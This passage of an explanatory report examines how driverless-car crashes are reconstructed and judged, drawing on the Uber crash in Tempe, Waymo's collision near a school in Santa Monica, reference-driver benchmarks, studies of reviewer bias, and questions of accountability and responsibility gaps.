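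Radar detected the woman from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor failure on the trip. However, the perception software repeatedly reclassified her, and the prediction software made this much worse by discarding the record of where she had been each time her classification changed. The system treated an unknown object without a history as stationary. The planner therefore received a series of unrelated objects, most of them stationary, instead of one woman walking steadily across the road.

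The NTSB found that the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB also reports that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Discarding the history therefore mattered at least as much as the gap in the design.

The planning fault came just before the crash. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently without need. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely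 to soften a collision.

Removing the pause, which has attracted much of the attention, would have achieved little on its own because Uber had also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at roughly 35 km/h. An investigator who stopped after finding the pause would not have recommended changing the limit.

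The investigation also covered how Uber staffed and supervised its testing. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, so the company had ample opportunity to learn that its software needed to handle them. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Video from its inward-facing cameras could have shown that this operator was looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* said the Board's technical evidence revealed a cascade of poor design decisions.

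### Running the crash again

In a counterfactual simulation, engineers rerun a recorded event with one element changed. The Tempe investigation produced two, including one by Volvo of the emergency braking it had built into the car. That braking switched off whenever Uber's system drove, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, in 20 versions that varied the woman's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

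Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant pace. It also had an interest in showing that its product worked. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians. The result still supports the Board's finding that switching the system off removed a layer of protection, but it is much weaker evidence that the woman would have lived.

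Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This suggests that the data were enough for a good prediction at that point, when braking at about 2.3 m/s² would have stopped the car. But Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they wrote the new version, so the rerun is weak evidence of how it would handle the next unusual pedestrian. To find out, they would need to test it on events they had not studied.

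Anyone running a simulation of this kind also has to assume how other people would have responded. A pedestrian who hears a car braking may stop, run or step back, and no recording of the original event can show which she would have done.

### One probable cause

The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. The probable-cause statement mentions the automated driving system only as something the operator should have monitored, although the Board's findings discuss the system's limitations at length.

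Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts nearly all of the Board's analysis but calls its conclusion astonishing. The Board had explained that people are bad at watching a reliable machine, and that Uber put the operator in this position, because she had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Green suggests that the Board followed a tradition of calling the last event before a crash its cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. The 94 percent figure for human error that Lobel cites has the same weakness. Green would ask instead who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had much more of both than the operator, whom prosecutors later charged, but so did the pedestrian, whose behaviour Green thinks was probably the main cause.

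The Board made its choice because it concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a police test, observers could see a person in dark clothing at the roadside from 637 feet (194 metres) away. However, the officer at the wheel was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so the test is better evidence of what was visible than of what an ordinary driver would have noticed. Green's test is more useful for preventing the next death, since the company could change the software, staffing and supervision for every car. When nobody is at the wheel, a reviewer who looks for the last person who could have acted may find only a remote assistant or no one.

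### Whom to compare the car with

Traffic law is the most familiar standard. It can be precise, as with a speed limit, but it often places duties on both parties. Arizona required the woman in Tempe to give way to vehicles, and also required drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian". Her breach therefore didn't excuse whoever was driving. Obeying the law is also only a minimum standard, because a speed that is legal on an empty street may be reckless beside a playground.

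The British and UN rules set a more demanding standard, that of a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to what might happen as well as to what has already happened. A reviewer needs numbers to apply this standard, but it contains none, and the choice of reaction time alone can decide a case.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out *d* metres ahead of a car with speed *v*. The driver reacts after *t* seconds, during which the car covers *vt* metres, and then brakes at a steady rate *a* over the distance that is left. The speed at impact is

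impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*))

If the figure under the root is zero or less, the car stops in time. If *vt* is greater than *d*, the car hits the pedestrian before the brakes come on, and the formula doesn't apply. The table uses a speed of 50 km/h, a distance of 25 metres and braking at 7 m/s².

| Reaction time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Stops about 8 metres short |
| 0.5 | Stops about 4 metres short |
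| 0.8 | Stops just short |
| 1.0 | Hits at about 22 km/h |
| 1.25 | Hits at about 33 km/h |
| 1.5 | Hits at about 42 km/h |

A robotaxi that hit this pedestrian at 30 km/h would look worse than a driver who reacts in 1.0 second and better than one who reacts in 1.5 seconds. Both reaction times are plausible for a human, so the company and a claimant's expert could each choose a defensible figure that favors their side. The reviewer should choose the reaction time before seeing the result, or publish the verdict for a range of reaction times.

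Approach speed matters just as much. If the driver who reacted more slowly had been travelling at 40 km/h when the pedestrian appeared, the impact speed would have been about 9 km/h instead of 42. At the same approach speed, the driver who reacted faster would have stopped about five metres short of the pedestrian.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced a model to replace the arbitrary reaction time by estimating when a person would respond to a developing conflict. The benchmark is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. According to Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, the company fitted NIEON to near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the danger. No real driver could stay this attentive all the time, since everybody looks away sometimes.

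Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo has used NIEON in simulations of such crashes. The Robot Report wrote that NIEON prevented 62 percent of the collisions and Waymo's system prevented 75 percent. NIEON also reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, compared with 93 percent for Waymo's system. These results suggest that constant attention would save many lives, although the simulated driver, who never looked away, still crashed in more than a third of cases.

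NIEON sets a high standard for attention but a low one for almost everything else. The modelled driver starts with the speed and position that the automated car had when the conflict began, so if the car approached too fast, the modelled driver does too. The comparison can therefore show that the car responded well to a danger, but not that it should have been in that position.

The company's newer model, ReD (for Reference Driver), could in principle close this gap. Waymo (2026) says it represents a careful and competent driver who chooses between braking and swerving and can anticipate trouble before a conflict begins. The underlying study, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), simulated a driver who holds beliefs about what other cars will do. Surprise builds up when events depart from those beliefs, and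 past a threshold the driver makes a new plan. The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of real people.

That is good evidence that ReD behaves like a human driver in those situations, but weaker evidence that it behaves like a careful one. The human data came largely from ordinary participants in driving simulators. When an oncoming car drifted into their lane at a medium angle, most of them crashed, and the model crashed in 82 percent of its runs. That fell to 52 percent when the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans. The verdict therefore depends on how much thinking a competent driver can do in a second, just as it depends on reaction time. None of the three conflicts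 involved a pedestrian. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has released its research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test the model.

Judging a manoeuvre by its result can be misleading. In the study, a version of the model with no uncertainty about the oncoming car's movements swerved early and avoided every crash with it. Schumann and colleagues note that this was better only in hindsight, because the same swerve could have caused a collision if the other driver had steered back into the proper lane.

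The strictest standard is the best that any machine could have done. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car in the worked example stops eight metres short of the pedestrian, so a car that hit the pedestrian would fail even if it had done better than every human. Engineers should use this standard because it shows where improvement is possible. It would be a strange basis for condemning a car, though. If reviewers judged each car by the best that car could have done, a company could escape criticism by fitting worse sensors, and if they judged it against a perfect car, perhaps no existing car would pass.

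### The Santa Monica collision

A collision in January 2026 shows how much the judgment of a vehicle's conduct can depend on the standard used. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the basic facts. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car with no one inside turned into a side street just after dropping off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

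Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the impact speed at under 6 mph (10 km/h). Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). It did not name the model or publish the inputs, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation from that account.

By the formula, if the car and the modelled human both braked at 7 m/s², the car braked over about 3.6 metres and the human over about 1.3 metres. At 17 mph, the car covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds, so the claimed advantage amounts to braking that much earlier. That is quite believable for a machine that doesn't have to move a foot to a pedal, and it could make a child's injury much less serious.

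But the comparison begins at 17 mph, and critics think a careful driver would have been going more slowly. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. The agency also mentioned a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area.

At 15 mph instead of 17, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl, assuming that she had appeared at the same distance and that the car had responded and braked in the same way. Over a given distance, the same braking removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removed 17² − 6², or 253, which is more than 15², or 225. Any speed below about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have been low enough. Waymo's model may be right about what an attentive driver would have done at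 17 mph and still not address the objection.

It is less clear whether the car broke a speed limit. The collision took place in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the collision. It may have been, but it could also have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 1 m/s², to 17 mph before it braked. The car's speed log would show which happened.

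Others defend the car. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the academic Riggs pointed out that Waymo's cars, unlike many human drivers, keep to the speed limit near schools, and that a faster car would have hurt her far more. These points favor the car when it is compared with typical drivers, but less so when it is compared with a careful driver, who expects children to cross in the wrong place, especially beside a line of cars dropping them off.

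On the published facts, the car was within the speed limit at the point of impact and probably did better than an attentive human who had arrived at the same speed. It did not do the best a machine could, because it could have passed the queue at 15 mph. Whether it drove as a careful and competent person would have depends on how much such a person slows down beside a queue like this one. Data on how local drivers pass the school at that hour would help answer this question but would not settle it.

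The official findings remain incomplete. The NTSB released a preliminary account on 3 March 2026 and has yet to determine a probable cause. NHTSA's opening summary described the child running from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's video evidence showed a queue at a stop sign. On 9 November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reported no outcome.

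### What logs and explanations cannot show

Even the detailed Tempe record had gaps. A slight communication delay left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel. The video alone would also have made the crash seem much harder for the operator to avoid than it was. The woman becomes visible on it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the recording suggested.

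Logs can also leave it unclear what a person was doing. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Records from streaming companies showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. These records and the video of her downward glances are strong evidence of distraction, but the phone was out of the camera's view, so no single record showed what she was looking at.

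Neural networks raise a harder problem, because a complete log of a network's outputs may not explain them. Suppose a network gives a woman pushing a bicycle a score of 0.6 for "bicycle" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". The scores show that it ranked the wrong label higher, but not why. The reason lies in millions of numbers set during training, none of which represents a rule such as "people who push bicycles are cyclists".

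Engineers have several ways to explain such a result afterwards. One is a heat map that marks the parts of the image to which the score was most sensitive. A map that highlights the wheels does not establish that the bicycle confused the network, because different methods can produce different maps for the same image, and some produce nearly the same map after engineers scramble much of what the network has learned. A map may look convincing only because it highlights what a person would have looked at.

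Explanations in words carry a similar risk. A system can learn to produce a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian" as it drives. If its training rewarded sentences that people find plausible, the sentence may fit the scene but have nothing to do with why the car slowed. A reviewer should treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

A better test is to remove the bicycle from the recorded scene, keep the woman, and run the same software again. If the software misses her in 70 of 100 slightly varied scenes with the bicycle and in 2 of 100 without it, the bicycle clearly matters in scenes like these. But the edited images may contain oddities that no camera would record, and the result may not hold at another distance, in other light or after a software update. If small differences in computer timing change the output, even rerunning the unedited recording may not reproduce the original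 mistake.

Such a test still would not show why the network had this weakness. Its training data may have included too few people pushing bicycles, or someone may have labelled them as cyclists. To find out, investigators have to check datasets, design documents and test results, and ask the people who made the choices. In Tempe, the software discarded a pedestrian's history each time her label changed, a design decision that engineers could describe in a sentence. In a car that turns camera images directly into a path, a failure may have no such simple explanation, and investigators may have to report that the software fails in a certain kind of scene for reasons nobody has established.

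## Errors that human reviewers make and how to limit them

Human reviewers can reach the wrong verdict even when the log is complete. An operator can measure how often its reviewers make errors, and in which direction, by giving them cases with known answers. Psychologists have measured several of these errors, though mostly in students and members of the public rather than in professional investigators.

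### Knowing how it ended

People tend to find an event more foreseeable once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic demonstration comes from a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff gave people a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. Some people read only the account. Others read a version with a final sentence that named one of the four as the true outcome, and this sentence was false in three of the four versions. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

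In one group of students, those who knew no outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. Telling people that an outcome had occurred raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. The supposed outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. A reviewer who searches a crash log for the warning sign is likewise using the outcome to judge which facts are relevant.

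FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, including a preregistered study from 2025. The original finding is therefore less secure than its fame suggests, but there is more direct evidence on how people judge accidents.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. A bridge operator on duty all winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. The instructions gave the students this threshold. One group acted as a planning committee before any flood had happened. The others acted as jurors and heard essentially the same testimony after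 a flood had damaged a bakery. Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

The groups were small, and a trial, unlike a planning meeting, may encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also say the committee may have been wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. If reviewers condemn a risk that engineers accepted before the car drove, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them misjudged it.

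Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same choice more harshly when it ends badly, even when the exact odds are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

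Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to consider the outcome. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome. The bias also appeared when the decision was a bet on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could not have known anything more. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* records the replication as successful, which makes outcome bias the better established of the two errors.

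Outcome bias can make reviewers too lenient as well as too harsh. A car that passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare usually doesn't hit her, and a reviewer who sees her ride on unharmed may rate the manoeuvre as acceptable. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so reviewing them too leniently may reduce a fleet's safety more than reviewing collisions too harshly.

Reviewers shouldn't ignore outcomes. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence when the judge knows less than the decision-maker did, and the law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when outcomes are informative. Suppose the claimed rate in a safety case is one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and the first occurs within 500,000 kilometres. If that rate were right, the chance of a collision that early would be about 5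 percent, so the reviewer has good reason to doubt the claim. The collision is much weaker evidence than the log about whether the car braked properly on this occasion.

### Whom people blame

A reviewer who knows the outcome must also decide who or what caused it. Whether people judge the car or the human more harshly depends on what is being compared.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine et al. (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows this gap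 on a 100-point scale.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas with one or five potential victims | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The gap was in the same direction each time but smallest in the most representative sample, so it would be unwise to expect a 17-point gap in a real jury. Awad and Levine attribute the gap to lower blame for the machine. In the second study, a machine received 75.6 points when driving alone, but 59.5 for the same failure when a human was there to correct it.

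People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a human driver when no human shares the driving. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 531 North American trial judges a case in which a taxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian who was glancing at her phone. Some judges read that glare from a mirrored building had fooled a human driver's eyes, and others read that it had fooled a driverless taxi's sensors. The second group also read that driverless cars had similar accident rates to human drivers. On average, judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the driverless taxi, compared with 43 percent to the human driver. The pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi bore at least half the fault, and 67 percent of judges put the driverless taxi's share that high, compared with 51 percent for the human-driven taxi.

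A second group of judges set damages for an identical injury. The average award was $330,000 against the driverless taxi and $256,000 against the human driver, but a few very large awards pulled the averages up, and the median was $100,000 in both cases. The evidence that judges see a machine's mistake as more blameworthy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they award higher damages for it.

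*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that Awad and Levine found reduced blame, whereas Franklin and colleagues found greater blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. *The Double Standard of Ownership* adds that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, though self-driving cars are often an exception. The two sets of results are compatible because a person in the car gives people someone else to blame, and when there is no such person, they compare the machine with what they think it should be able to do.

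Whom people blame also depends partly on how much control they think the human had and what they expect the car to be able to do. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Stewart (2026), in *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, asked roughly 400 people who was mainly to blame in four incidents involving self-driving cars. Of these, 156 blamed the driver in all four incidents and only 28 blamed the manufacturer in all four. But in three of the incidents, at least half said they would blame the manufacturer more if it had advertised that nobody needed to supervise the car.

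Control can't be the whole explanation, though. A study of fully driverless cars in China and South Korea, *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* ("Attribution of responsibility for accidents involving fully automated vehicles"), found that people held the cars' occupants more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, but didn't think they had more control.

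These findings suggest that the same review panel may be too hard on an empty robotaxi and too easy on one with a safety driver or a remote assistant. An operator can test for this by giving two groups of reviewers the same reconstruction and telling one group that a human was driving and the other that a machine was. Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment used such a test to detect a gap of nine points, but it needed hundreds of judges, so a company with 12 reviewers would have to combine results from many cases.

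Reviewers should also avoid treating the car as a person. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants divided responsibility for harm in several scenarios involving AI. On average, they assigned 40 percent to the programmer, 35 percent to the company, 17 percent to the government and 8 percent to the AI. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it more responsibility and the company less. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to ask on review forms which component failed and which team approved it, instead of what the car "decided".

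### Hiding the outcome at first

Warning reviewers about hindsight is the easiest safeguard, but it doesn't seem to work. In some of the flood trials, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no warning. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which warnings, appeals to try harder and rewards for unbiased answers also failed. Having people write down reasons another outcome might have occurred has worked better, though it only reduces the bias.

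Hiding the outcome tackles the cause directly. Lawyers have proposed splitting trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn the result, but jurors can usually guess that there was an accident, or there would be no trial. A robotaxi operator has an advantage here because it holds recordings of millions of similar situations that ended well. It could organise the first stage of a review as follows:

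1. Someone outside the panel cuts the recording before the outcome and mixes it with clips of similar situations in which nothing happened.
2. The cuts come at varying distances from any danger, because reviewers would soon learn that a clip ending beside a parked van means a collision.
3. Each reviewer writes down what could happen next, how likely it is and what a careful driver would do.
4. The panel then sees the rest of the recording. Reviewers may change their assessment, but they must record the change and the reason for it.

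The planning committee in the flood experiment shows what this can achieve, since its members judged the risk without knowing about the flood. No comparable trial with crash reviewers has tested the whole procedure, and the procedure can't work for a crash that has been on the news. The fourth step is essential because some failures come after the impact. For example, a panel that never saw the end of the Cruise recording would not have known that the car dragged the woman.

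Fixing the standard beforehand protects reviewers less than one might expect. The flood jurors had an exact threshold of 10 percent but still reached a different result from the committee, because they had to estimate the probability themselves. A fixed standard works best when it leaves little to estimate. Reviewers can measure whether a car kept the required following distance, and the answer is the same whether or not anyone was hurt. Fixing a benchmark driver's reaction time in advance also leaves less to estimate. For questions that need judgement, such as how much a car should slow down beside a school, reviewers still need to give their first answer without knowing the outcome.

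### Deference to the car's own account

A reviewer usually watches a replay with coloured boxes around the objects that the software detected. The boxes save time, but they draw attention to those objects, so the reviewer can easily overlook a pedestrian without a box. If the software labels an object "bicycle", the reviewer may start by asking how the car should have treated a bicycle, before checking that it is one.

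Stewart tested how well people notice such mistakes. In his experiment, 62 people watched almost 16 minutes of driving video in which boxes and small pictures showed how a sign-reading system had supposedly interpreted the road signs. He had planted seven errors, in which the system appeared to miss or misread a sign. On average, viewers found 15 percent of them. Before watching, some viewers read that the system was very reliable and others that it was at an early stage and might have bugs. Neither the description nor the spacing of the errors made a difference to the result.

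The 15 percent figure doesn't apply directly to professional reviewers, because finding a misread road sign in a moving video is a different task from studying one crash for a week. But the result suggests that telling reviewers to be sceptical of the software won't be enough to prevent errors. More time doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the people who reviewed Michigan's automated fraud accusations still let many wrong ones through.

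Changing the order in which reviewers see the evidence may help more. They can first watch the unmarked video, list every road user they see and describe what each is doing. They then switch on the boxes and compare the two accounts. Any road user who appears in only one account needs an explanation. The evidence for this order is indirect. Fischhoff's participants could not set aside an outcome they had already read, which suggests that withholding information works better than asking people to forget it. Even unmarked video may show less than a person at the scene could see, as in Tempe.

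### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same event because one of them made a mistake or because the standard is unclear. An operator can find out how often this happens only if the reviewers work independently, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may agree just to be polite.

The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can look impressive when nearly all cases are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each assess 1,000 events and each flag 50 as dangerous, but only 30 events are on both lists. They agree on those 30 and on the 930 that neither flagged, which makes 96 percent. But if each had picked 50 events at random, they would still have agreed about 90.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

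kappa = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, the reviewers agree on fewer than half of the 70 events that at least one of them considers dangerous. A third reviewer can settle individual cases, but if most disputes concern the same kind of situation, the operator should clarify the standard.

Double review also catches mistakes that one person misses. Many European breast-screening programmes have two specialists read each X-ray for this reason, and the second finds some cancers that the first overlooked. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of dangerous events and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. Double review helps less when some events are hard for everyone to spot. If nobody can find 10 in every 100 dangerous events, two reviewers who each miss 20 percent overall will both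 miss about 11 percent, assuming their other misses are unrelated.

The main weakness of double review is that both reviewers can make the same error. If both know that a child was hurt, both are subject to hindsight bias, and their agreement can make a biased verdict look reliable. The second reviewer is most useful when he or she has a different background or works from different evidence, such as the unmarked video.

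### Rare errors and planted ones

Including uneventful clips helps to hide the outcome from reviewers, but it also makes dangerous cases rarer and so easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 in 100 did. Unlike a safety driver, whose attention fades within minutes, a crash reviewer can pause and rewind. But a reviewer who has passed 300 harmless clips in a row has little reason to expect anything in the next one. Shorter shifts and a change of task help with tiredness but not with this problem, because dangerous events remain just as rare.

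The Global Privacy Assembly recommends planting known errors in the work that human overseers review, because this measures how many errors they find. Airport security uses the same method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice them.

Suppose an operator plants 100 errors among 10,000 real events, and the reviewers find 80 of them. Their measured detection rate is 80 percent, although with 100 trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 71 to 87 percent. Suppose they also find 40 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 50 real errors (40/0.8), and the reviewers missed about 10.

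That estimate depends heavily on the condition. If half of the planted errors were obvious, such as a car running a red light, and half were subtle, such as a late reaction to a cyclist, the reviewers might have found 49 obvious errors and 31 subtle ones. The same 40 real errors they found would then allow several conclusions.

| If the real errors resemble | Detection rate | Estimated real errors | Missed |
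|---|---|---|---|
| The obvious planted errors | 98% | 41 | 1 |
| The whole planted set | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| The subtle planted errors | 62% | 65 | 25 |

The operator should report the detection rate for each kind of planted error, because a single average can hide a serious weakness. Someone outside the review team should choose which errors to plant, because the operator could raise the average by planting easy ones.

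The 80 percent is the share of dangerous events that reviewers catch, not the share of their verdicts that are right. It also does not mean that a fifth of the events they passed were dangerous. If they caught 40 dangerous events and missed 10 among the nearly 10,000 that they passed, only about 1 in 1,000 of the passed events was dangerous. To measure how often reviewers wrongly flag good driving, the operator also needs uneventful cases with known answers. If they wrongly flag 2 percent of about 9,950 harmless events, they produce about 199 false alarms alongside the 40 correct flags, so only about one flag in six is correct.

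The detection rate also affects how far to trust a sample in which reviewers find no errors. If they find no failures in a random sample of 3,000 junction crossings, this supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only if they notice every failure. With a detection rate of 80 percent, the bound rises to 1 in 800. If reviewers detected failures at the same rate as Stewart's viewers, it would be about 1 in 150.

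Planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the editing. The operator must also remove them from the records, so that nobody changes the fleet's software because of an event that never happened. A harder problem is that people can plant only errors they have thought of. Near misses and crashes that surprised engineers at the operator or at other companies are a good source of new test cases.

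## Who is accountable and what an injured person can obtain

When a review finds that a driverless car drove badly, four duties may follow: to explain what happened, to compensate the people it hurt, to accept a penalty and to prevent a repeat. Each requires different proof, and a company can perform one while neglecting the others.

| Duty | Who can demand it | What they usually have to show |
|---|---|---|
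| Explain | The injured person, relatives and regulators | That the company's car was involved |
| Compensate | The injured person or relatives | Carelessness, a defect, or only that the car caused the injury, depending on the law |
| Accept a penalty | The state, and in some countries a civil jury | A breach of the law, often a deliberate or reckless one |
| Prevent a repeat | Regulators, on behalf of everyone who may meet the fleet | A real risk that the failure will recur |

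People who argue about whether anyone is "accountable" for an automated car often confuse the duties to explain a failure, compensate the injured person, fix the fault and accept a penalty. Suppose a robotaxi breaks a cyclist's wrist because of a rare fault that careful testing could not have found. The company doesn't deserve a penalty, but the cyclist still needs an explanation and money for her treatment, and the fault needs to be fixed to protect other cyclists. If the car instead runs a red light at an empty junction because engineers ignored a known fault, the company deserves a penalty even though there is nobody to compensate.

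### Whether anyone is to blame

People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and the operator can follow the instructions, so one of them answers for the result. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine changes its behaviour by learning, nobody has enough control over it to deserve blame. He called this a responsibility gap. The maker can't predict how such a machine will act in a new situation, and the operator may be unable to correct it.

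Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007 after considering who could be blamed. Programmers who warned of a weapon's limits can't fairly be blamed for choices they could not predict. The officer who sent it into battle did not choose its targets. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought it wrong to use such weapons if nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths. With a robotaxi, the candidates for blame would be the engineers, the passenger or remote assistant, and the car.

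Both arguments infer that nobody controlled the risk because nobody could predict the particular act, and that inference is weak. An engineer can't know which pedestrian the software will fail to detect, but she can estimate how often it will fail and advise against releasing it. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes doesn't know whom they will hit either, but people would still blame it. In the Tempe case, Uber's engineers had chosen to have the software discard a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. They could have foreseen that this was dangerous, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular crash.

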